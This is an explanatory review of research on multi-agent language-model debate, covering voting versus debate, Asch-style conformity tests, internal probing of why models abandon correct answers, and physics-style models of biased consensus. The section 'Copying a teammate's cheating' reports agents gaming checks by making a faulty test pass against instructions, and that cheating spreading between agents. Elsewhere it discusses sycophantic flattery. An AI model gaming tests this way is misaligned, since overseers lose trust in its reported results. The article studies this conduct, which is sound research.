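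Agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues see this as social influence, but an agent that reasons well should also become less confident in its answer when all the others disagree. In a further experiment, the researchers told the agents that they would earn a point for every correct answer and should maximise their total, but this did not reduce the switches from right to wrong. An agent persuaded by its peers would still switch under that instruction, so the result doesn't settle whether the agents switched in order to agree or because they were persuaded.

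Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested mixed teams of five agents from two models. A Llama and Ministral team scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after private revision. The better of the two models scored 39.3% when debating copies of itself. In the other three combinations of team and test, debate did worse than private revision. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions.

### The argument that voting does most of the work

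In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that debate should not be expected to improve answers. In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself, which is a standard way of updating a belief from observations.

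Let *a* be an agent's count for the correct answer and *S* the sum of all its counts. Its belief in the correct answer is then *p* = *a*/*S*. If *n* agents share this belief and all see one another's answers, on average *np* of them will answer correctly, and the expected new belief is

(*a* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = (*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

The belief may rise or fall in a particular debate, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. For example, suppose five agents each start with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that *p* = 0.6. If all five answer correctly, their belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73. If only one does, it drops to 7/15, or 0.47. The average over all outcomes is still 0.6.

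Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy. Each of these agents is right 60% of the time, but a majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time. If they exchange answers once before voting, this falls slightly, to 67.5%, because a chance run of wrong answers now affects every agent. Choi and colleagues also prove that larger groups of independent voters can become more reliable even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as the correct answer is the single most likely one at the start.

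In one set of experiments, five agents took seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting without debate averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Simple arithmetic had a large influence on the Qwen average, because Qwen scored 99% on that test by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. Without that test, voting and two-round debate are level at about 73% for Qwen, while voting is still about 2.5 points ahead of two-round debate for Llama.

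### Testing the assumptions

The martingale result assumes identical agents that count every answer equally, whatever reasoning comes with it, so a correct proof has no more influence than a guess. People hold debates because they expect good arguments to win, which these assumptions rule out. They also leave out the possibility that an agent reasons better on a second attempt, as the Qwen agents apparently did even when they read unrelated text.

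Voting favors the correct answer only when models are more likely to give it than any other answer. On questions where a particular mistake is more common, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose that mistake. The group can then improve only if some models change their answers.

If arguments made no difference, debates should turn correct majorities into wrong ones about as often as the reverse. Li and colleagues counted both. One of their runs, with GLM-4.6 on 200 questions, fits the prediction well:

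| | Final majority correct | Final majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial majority correct | 146 | 6 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, although 11 questions switched between right and wrong. But across 6,525 debates with four small models, accuracy rose by 8.5 points, with 251 collapses and 804 corrections. This is an indirect test because the theorem is about individual beliefs, not majorities, but random drift is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. Accuracy also fell in some debates. In the GSM-Hard debates among Ministral agents, group accuracy dropped from 27.7% to 20.7%, and Qwen's score on simple arithmetic in *Debate or Vote* dropped from 76% after two rounds to 67% after three. The martingale is best treated as a baseline from which real debates can depart in either direction.

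Stopping every debate early would be a poor safeguard. Always keeping the initial majority answer would have prevented the 251 collapses but also the 804 corrections, so it would be worthwhile only if losing a correct answer did at least 3.2 times as much harm as missing a correction.

A net gain over the first vote still doesn't prove that debate is worth the extra computation. Three agents that answer once and then debate for three rounds produce 12 responses, while the initial vote uses only three. It would be fairer to compare debate with a vote among 12 independent agents, or with private revision that uses the same number of responses. Private revision did about as well as debate once ties received partial credit.

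Stronger models seem to collapse less often. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Phi-4-mini lost 10.2%. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each lost only one correct majority in 200 debates, or under 1% of those they had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers about as often as Llama but lost only 2 of 93 correct majorities. Harder questions can still produce many changes. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Mistral Small 4 had 20 collapses and 21 corrections, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 10 collapses and 47 corrections. Some of DeepSeek's corrections may reflect initial answers that the scoring program could not read, as happened with this model on MMLU-Pro.

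## Why a model abandons its own answer

Suppose an agent answers C in round 1, reads that three peers chose F, and answers F in round 2. It may have been persuaded, or it may have conformed. But some models also change their answers when they are just asked again, and some react to the wording of the prompt. A transcript can look the same in all four cases, so researchers have built experiments that vary these influences separately.

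### Asch's line experiments

Most of these experiments follow a psychology experiment described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Asch seated a student with six to eight others and asked each of them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line. People judging alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students went along with the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

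The error rate was 3.6% with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and larger majorities added little. Unanimity mattered more than the majority's size. When one other person gave correct answers, students made a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority cut the error rate to 9%.

Some students who yielded to the group told Asch, "I am wrong, they are right." Others did not want to spoil his results. Psychologists now call the first influence informational, because people treat others' answers as evidence, and the second normative, because people go along to fit in. Franzen and Mader (2023) replicated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when money was at stake.

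### Majority size and past behaviour

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted the design for 11 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered 3,299 multiple-choice questions alone and then after six scripted peers. In the "wrong guidance" test the peers immediately gave a wrong answer. In the "trust" test they were right in earlier discussions and wrong in the last one, and in the "doubt" test they were wrong earlier and right in the last one. The figures are the share of questions that a model got right alone but wrong in the group:

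| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but a model that fails the doubt test has rejected an answer on which all six peers agree, which is closer to distrust than to conformity. The trust test better measures how earlier discussions affect conformity. Llama3-70B's rate in that test rose from 33.9% after one discussion to 44.4% after five.

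The results on majority size are mixed. Llama3-70B's doubt rate dropped from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three. For Qwen2-72B, one dissenter among the six raised the trust rate from about 30% to 39.9%, the opposite of what Asch found in people.

Other tests agree better with Asch. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-3-8B did much worse when its peers all gave the same wrong answer, but adding peers had little effect when their answers differed. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the arguments of four other models. It abandoned a correct answer in about 13% of cases when three of the four were wrong and in 80% when all four were. But when the same arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, it changed its answer 60% of the time with only three of the four peers wrong.

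Asking a model why it switched often does not reveal the cause. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 answers in which they had followed their peers. Llama3-70B acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### Separating the causes of a flip

A model that answers differently in a group than it did alone might have changed its answer anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no peer information, with only its peers' answers, and with its peers' answers and reasoning.

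Take the agent that first answered C and has three peers at F. Its three new answers determine how Hao and colleagues classify it:

| No peers | Answers only | Answers and reasoning | Classification | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not C | any | any | instability | 1,923 (37%) |
| C | F | any | strict conformity | 960 (18%) |
| C | C | F | adoption after reading the reasoning | 487 (9%) |
| C | C | C | stable | 1,687 (32%) |

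The remaining 143 of the 5,200 cases fit none of these patterns, for instance because the agent moved to an answer that no peer had given. Without the first column, a researcher would see that 47% of agents flipped after reading their peers' answers and might attribute every flip to the peers, even though more than half of those agents also changed their answers without any peers.

Answers to these questions are more likely to change, since copies of a model mostly disagree when the model is unsure. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without peers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. In a separate test on GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

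Some of the 960 cases of strict conformity are probably chance, because an agent that kept C in the one extra call might have switched to F in another. The 487 agents that switched answers only after reading the reasoning come closest to being persuaded, but as a group they did not become more accurate. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

### Conformity without a speaker

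An agent that follows its peers' answers may be reacting to the peers or just to the repeated text. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated these two causes by removing the peers. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read a short inserted text, and answered again. In most conditions, the text had six lines giving the same wrong answer, usually the model's second most likely answer.

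| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is E", when there is no option E | 15.2% |
| "Person 1: The answer is B", and so on | 57.4% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Named peers who sound fairly sure of B | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors who say B | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the lines were not attributed to anyone. Labelling them as coming from numbered people reduced it, while attributing them to the expert panel added 13 points. Presenting the same text as a retrieved reference had as large an effect as the expert panel. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and give it more weight if it looks authoritative. Alternatively, a model may assume that an unattributed statement comes from whoever wrote the prompt, who would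 normally deserve more trust than "Person 1". The experiment can't rule out such an implied speaker, but it shows that a high flip rate alone is not evidence of peer pressure.

Arguments and the number of supporters can both matter. Kumarappan and Mujoo varied them separately with three anonymous "perspectives" that all favoured the same wrong answer. The strong arguments came from models told to be persuasive, and the weak ones from models told to write near-nonsense. In half the tests, a final line stated that all three agreed. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its correct answer this often:

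| | No closing line | "All three perspectives agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 10% | 46% |
| Strong arguments | 36% | 81% |

Better arguments added 26 to 36 points. The closing line added 35 to 45, although the model could have worked out everything in it from the arguments. These prompts ended with the words "The correct answer is (", so the model had to choose without reasoning first. In a similar test with named peers, removing that ending lowered the rate from 76% to 46%.

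Models may sometimes defer for reasons other than evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. Making a vote public adds no information about the question, so this effect resembles normative influence. It could also be imitation, since the models were trained on a great deal of text about how people behave in public.

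### What the model represents when it yields

Researchers can also look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state of thousands of numbers. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns the state at a given layer into a ranking of the words the model is inclined to produce.

Ni and Zou asked questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to answer "In which country is Marie Curie's birthplace?", the model must identify Warsaw before it can answer Poland. After the agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave another answer, such as Austria. Nobody mentioned Warsaw. If Warsaw still ranks among the top 100 words in the agent's internal layers after it switches to Austria, the agent still represents the premise of its old answer. They measured how often this happened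 across selected layers and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means no trace beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum.

In a second version, they hid the agent's own first answer, because the agent could otherwise have worked backwards from Poland to Warsaw.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
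|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The premise scores are for agents that gave in. With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the original premise, so they could work it out from the question while stating the majority's answer. But this representation was often weak. With the first answer visible, giving in reduced the four models' scores, in table order, to 89%, 52%, 28% and 6% of what they were on the same questions when the peers agreed with the agent.

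A model can also represent a premise without believing it, just as a person who has accepted someone else's answer can still remember the reasoning behind their own. To see whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it inside agents that had given in. At the best setting, the original answer became the most likely again in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated place. Strengthening the premise had no clear effect in Gemma or Llama. Counting the answers that agents represented internally was not reliably better than counting the answers they gave.

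Kumarappan and Mujoo looked for the layer at which peer pressure takes effect. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on a question without peers, saved its internal state at one layer, and inserted that state into a run with peers. If this brings back the correct answer, peer pressure has already affected the model's state by that layer. Inserting the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. The correct answer began to return at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards it regained almost all of the probability it had lost.

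They conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the features the model uses for its normal reasoning, but their attempt to reverse this only partly supports that conclusion. Resetting the 100 most affected features lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 22 percentage points but raised that of the correct answer by less than 4, so most of the lost probability went to other wrong answers.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) examines cases where a single user states an opinion, and places the critical change much later, at layer 32 of the same Llama model. Layer 32 is the last layer, so a swap there nearly replaces the answer itself and does not show where the change begins.

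### Whether training for agreeableness is the cause

One common explanation for why a model abandons its own answer is that people prefer agreement, so models learn to agree. Developers train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

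There is good evidence that training can make models too ready to agree with users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Debate programs can put peers' answers where a user's message would go, so a habit of agreeing with users could plausibly extend to peers. Ni and Zou's results fit this account, because a model trained to be agreeable might work out one answer and state another. But they did not compare base models with assistants, so their results don't show which stage of training is responsible.

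Kumarappan and Mujoo did make that comparison, in four model families. The figures show how often each version gave up a correct answer when three peers argued for a wrong one:

| Family | Named peers: base | Named peers: assistant | Shown as own messages: base | Shown as own messages: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 76% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
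| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 15% | 57% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 8% | 92% | 43% |

Each version was tested only on questions it had already answered correctly with high confidence, so the two versions' question sets differ somewhat. On questions both versions could answer, the base model yielded at least as often as the version with later training in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Mistral. Yielding therefore doesn't require preference training. Later training greatly reduced yielding in Gemma and in one of the two Qwen comparisons.

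The result is limited evidence against the agreeableness account, because a base model may choose the group's answer for a different reason than an assistant does. A base model continues documents. If a document contains three arguments for A, a statement that everyone agrees on A, and the words "The correct answer is (", then A is a sensible continuation even if it is false. The base model may therefore be predicting the text, even if the assistant is deferring to the group. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because turning a base model into an assistant involves other steps too, including training on example responses.

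Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a mathematical result by Shapira and colleagues that RLHF amplifies a tendency already present in the base model. Mistral's results with named peers fit that, but Gemma's don't. A better test would train the same base model twice, on preference data that differs only in whether it rewards agreement. For now, preference training probably contributes in some models, but it can't be the only cause.

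### Copying a teammate's cheating

Most of the models above are small or old. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether newer ones copy forbidden behaviour as well as answers. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

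Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Vaid then controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
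| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, and the wording of the prompt seems to explain much of the difference. The team prompt included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave lone agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

As in Hu and Qu's experiment, the effect barely depended on having a peer. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The acceptance label mattered more, with copying falling from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one cheated. Vaid proposes that an accepted cheat both acts as permission and shows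 how to pass the test, and that a rejected one still shows how.

Cheating could also carry over to another task. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. The cheating rate was 70% when the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% when it had been empty. In networks of 256 agents that each saw the code of six neighbours, with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. But on a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

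Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and can't say which part of its training made the difference, but the result shows that a capable model need not copy a cheat it sees.

### When deferring is rational

An agent that never deferred would waste information. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that every agent is right 70% of the time. One agent answers A, and *m* peers all answer B. If they all judged independently, the odds that B is correct are

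(0.7 / 0.3)^(*m* − 1) to 1

because one peer's answer cancels out the agent's own. With one peer the odds are even. With two, B is right 70% of the time, and with three, 84%. An agent with better information should hold out for longer. If it is right 99% of the time and its peers only 70%, it takes six of them to outweigh its answer.

By this reasoning, the students who yielded in Asch's experiments had some reason to do so. Each could match the lines more than 99% of the time and had no reason to think the others were any worse, so if two others independently disagreed with a student, the student was probably wrong. Their mistake was to assume the others' answers were independent. Many students suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first to speak, which would make the whole majority count as one opinion, but they went along anyway.

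Language models are also strongly influenced by how many peers give an answer. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o agents four constructed peer answers. The agents were right 6% of the time when no peer was correct, 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. The number of peers is not the only influence, however. In the earlier experiment, after adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's first answer, wrong agents adopted a peer's correct answer 33% of the time, while correct agents adopted a wrong one 24% of the time.

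But the majority was rarely right on those questions. Among agents that started wrong and did not change when asked again alone, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority. All five agents were copies of GPT-4o, so their errors often coincided.

Models can also mistake repetition for independent support. In a test on two models, Hu and Qu found that six identical lines with no named speaker overturned 75% of correct answers, compared with 63% for lines from six differently named speakers. An agent that discounted repetition would change its answer more often in response to the named speakers. Debates produce the same kind of repetition when agents copy one another in earlier rounds.

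## How noise, conformity and group size decide the outcome

Experiments with scripted peers measure how one agent reacts to a fixed majority. In a debate the peers react too, so a small shift in round 2 changes what everyone reads in round 3. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) describes this feedback with a physics model of magnets. Each atom points up or down. Its neighbours push it to point the same way they do, while heat makes it flip at random. If the neighbours' influence is strong enough compared with the heat, most of the atoms end up pointing the same way. Okawa replaces the atoms with agents that choose between two answers.

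### The update rule

Let *m* be net agreement, the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. It is 1 if everyone chooses A, −1 if everyone chooses B, and 0 at an even split. Seven votes to four gives *m* = 3/11, or 0.27. For a group of identical agents, Okawa's rule for the next round is

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(λ*z* · *m*(*t*) + *h*) / *T*]

- λ is conformity, the pull that one peer's answer has on an agent.
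- *z* is the number of peers whose answers an agent sees. Since *z* · *m* is roughly the number of those peers backing A minus the number backing B, λ*z* · *m* is their combined pull.
- *h* is the initial bias, an agent's own lean towards A. It is negative if the agent leans towards B.
- *T* is noise. Okawa equates it with the model's temperature. The noisier the choices, the less any pull matters.

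The function tanh turns the total pull into an average answer between −1 and 1. Under the rule, an agent chooses A with probability e^*x* / (e^*x* + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is everything inside the square brackets. Subtracting the probability of B gives the average answer, tanh *x*.

In round 1 there are no peers to read, so *m* = tanh(*h*/*T*). With *h*/*T* = 0.05, each agent chooses A 52.5% of the time, a lean that a tester could easily miss. What happens next depends on λ*z*/*T*:

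| Round | *m* if λ*z*/*T* = 0.5 | *m* if λ*z*/*T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

In the first group, 55% of agents end up choosing A. In the second, 98% do, although the agents started with the same bias.

The dividing line is λ*z*/*T* = 1. When *x* is small, tanh *x* is almost equal to *x*, so each round multiplies a small lead by about λ*z*/*T* and adds *h*/*T*. If the multiplier is 0.5, each round adds less than the last and the lead levels off at twice its starting value, but if it is 2, the lead grows until nearly everyone agrees.

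These figures are averages, and small groups deviate from them by chance. Okawa adds a random term that shrinks as the number of agents grows. In debates of three to ten agents, this term turns the sharp threshold into a gradual change. Chance also affects which answer wins. At λ*z*/*T* = 2, the group has a second stable state with *m* near −0.95 and moves towards it once *m* falls below −0.05. In a group of 11, a 6–5 split for B is past that point, and round 1 produces a majority for B 43% of the time.

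If A is the correct answer, a vote in round 1 would therefore be right 57% of the time. Under the rule, debate raises that figure only to about 60%, but the group is nearly unanimous whichever answer it reaches. In a group of 1,000 with the same λ*z*/*T*, leads that arise by chance are much smaller, and A wins more than 99% of the time.

### Investment choices and judging

Okawa first looked for this pattern in two practical tasks, each with seven rounds. In the first, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000 in five assets, and Okawa measured bias as the share invested in the United States. In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5 or six copies of GPT-4 judged 148 pairs of answers, with one answer from each model in every pair. Bias in this task meant preferring the answer written by the judges' own model.

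At temperatures below 0.5, groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds. They also earned lower investment returns and agreed less with human judges. At higher temperatures, the initial bias had less effect. The return figures are weak evidence because, as Okawa acknowledges, they cover only about five weeks (7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026), so the comparison with human judges is more informative.

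In the update rule, however, temperature divides both the agent's own bias and the pull of its peers. An agent with a bias of *h* = 0.05 chooses A 52.5% of the time at *T* = 1 and 73% of the time at *T* = 0.1, even if it never sees another agent. More bias at low temperature therefore does not prove conformity. The growth in bias over the first rounds is better evidence, but agents might also have drifted if they had revised their answers without seeing their peers' answers, and Okawa did not test that.

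### Temperature, links and mixed models as controls

In two simpler tasks that allowed closer control, agents either chose between the letters O and I or assigned a job, such as arranging food or coordinating security, to Jane or John. Neither task has a correct answer, so Okawa counts any agreement beyond an even split as bias. Okawa could also strengthen the bias by raising the score a model gave one option before it chose. Across GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, low temperatures turned even weak biases into near-unanimity, while high temperatures usually prevented it.

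Okawa also found that the consensus weakened when each agent could see fewer peers, as the rule predicts. For example, with λ = 0.15 and *T* = 1, reducing the number of visible peers from ten to five lowers λ*z*/*T* from 1.5 to 0.75. Letting models sample from a wider range of likely words, another way to add noise, weakened the consensus too.

The effect of showing agents one another's confidence is unclear, because Okawa's figure caption lists it as lowering conformity and the main text lists it as raising it. The text also concludes that all four design changes in the figure reduced biased consensus. That conclusion is doubtful too, because one of the four is a prompt that makes agents more sycophantic, which both the caption and the text list as raising conformity.

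By fitting the rule to how *m* changed from one round to the next, Okawa estimated λ and *h* for each model. In the Jane and John task:

| Models | Conformity λ | Gender bias *h* |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | highest | negative |
| Llama, and Qwen before its final tuning | positive | near zero |
| GPT models | negative | varies between models |

Okawa interprets the negative values for GPT models as weaker conformity. Taken literally, they mean agents move away from the majority, which would shrink a lead or make the group oscillate. That is hard to reconcile with the behavior of GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the main examples of biased consensus. Low temperature may partly explain this by strengthening each agent's own bias. The fit may also be unreliable for models whose answers barely change between rounds.

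As a stricter test of the rule, Okawa estimated the parameters for GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek from groups of three identical agents, then used them to predict how mixed groups would behave. The predictions were close. Across different strengths of added bias, *m* ended between −0.7 and 0.5 in the identical groups and between −0.5 and 0.2 in the mixed ones.

The rule explains why mixing helps. Near an even split, the average of λ*z*/*T* across the agents determines whether a small lead keeps growing. If two agents have a value of 1.2 and the third has 0.3, the average is 0.9, and the lead does not keep growing. If the third agent conformed as much as the others, the average would stay at 1.2, so mixing helps only if it adds agents that are less conformist or biased in another direction.

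Okawa also mixed temperatures within groups of the same model. The results compare groups at 1.5 with groups spread evenly around 1.5:

| | All agents at 1.5 | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Investment, return above the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging, bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging, performance | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

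All four differences favour mixing, but each is small enough to be due to chance, and the rule gives no reason to expect a larger benefit. Temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 give an average 1/*T* of 0.669, compared with 0.667 when every agent is at 1.5, so the mixed groups are, if anything, slightly closer to runaway agreement.

### The same curve in larger groups

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested the same S-shaped curve on nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model. It used 100 pairs of opinions, from renewable energy versus fossil fuels to cats versus dogs. In groups of 50, one randomly chosen agent at a time read a list of everyone else's opinions and stated which side of the pair it supported. The curve fitted almost every combination of model and opinion pair.

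De Marzo and colleagues write β for the quantity that corresponds to λ*z*/*T*. They also worked out when a group can stay in a majority that goes against its own bias. This is possible if β is above 1 and the bias, measured as *h*/(λ*z*), is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

The formula is easier to grasp as the strongest preference for A that can still leave a group stuck on B:

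| β | Largest bias in the formula | Chance of choosing A when peers are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

At β = 3, agents that choose A 93% of the time when their peers are evenly divided may still remain almost unanimous for B if they start that way. The group stays locked in because each agent responds to the others, not because any agent ignores its peers.

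When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured, the formula distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. More than 60% of opinion pairs fell in the lock-in range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy, even when nearly every agent started with fossil fuels, because the model's own preference was strong enough to outweigh the majority. Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

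These experiments support the shape of the curve but not all of Okawa's explanation. If temperature divided the pull, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut β to a fifth. De Marzo and colleagues found almost no change on two models and three opinion pairs. One possible reason is that they shuffled the list and renamed the agents before every choice, so much of the randomness may have come from changes to the prompt, which temperature doesn't control. They also didn't test the higher temperatures at which Okawa's groups became less biased, so a high setting may still help, though not necessarily in proportion to the temperature.

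De Marzo and colleagues found that β stayed level or rose slightly between groups of 20 and groups of 500. It would have risen about 25-fold if every extra peer added the same pull, so agents seem to respond mostly to the proportion of peers on each side. Showing an agent fewer peers may therefore do less than Okawa's formula suggests, at least in large groups, where a sample of 20 peers has nearly the same proportions as the whole.

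### The naming game

In both sets of experiments, agents see a list of answers from many peers. Groups can also reach agreement when agents meet only in pairs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, showed this with the naming game, an established model of how a population comes to share a word. It works as follows:

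1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules and a record of its last five meetings, then picks a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Both choices go into each agent's record, and the program picks another pair.

Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters agreed on one letter, even though no agent sees a count of the whole group's choices and the prompt describes a game between two players. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups agreed within 15 population rounds. A population round has as many meetings as the group has agents.

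The winning letters were not random, even for models that showed no preference on their first choice. The early choices of Llama 3.1 70B between the letters Q and M show how this can happen:

| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It played Q and its partner played M | 95% |
| It played M and its partner played Q | 0.5% |
| It played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |
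| It played M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |

After one mismatch, an agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter, whichever letter that is. After two, it starts to favour M. The last two rows show the same history with the letters swapped, so an unbiased agent that chose M 55% of the time in the first of them would choose it 45% of the time in the second. By the third meeting, agents choose M 56% of the time overall. Agents then meet more partners who play M, which increases M's lead. A test of a single agent with no history would miss this bias.

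Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. When given the rules, most of the 14 models they tested identified a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as a good strategy.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they asked believed they had only one partner. If every agent stuck to the first word that worked, different pairs would settle on different words and the group would not agree. They add that knowledge of the game can't explain why one of two equivalent letters wins more often. This is a good answer about the bias towards one letter, but familiarity with coordination games may still make these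 models better at agreeing than they would be in an unfamiliar task.

### From two agents to ten thousand

Running thousands of language models for thousands of meetings would be very expensive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by extracting each model's policy, a table that gives the probability of each word for every possible memory. With two words, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have

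1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues gave the model the corresponding prompt and read the scores it assigned to the two words. They converted the scores into probabilities at a temperature of 0.5. Simulated agents then looked up their probabilities in the table instead of querying the model.

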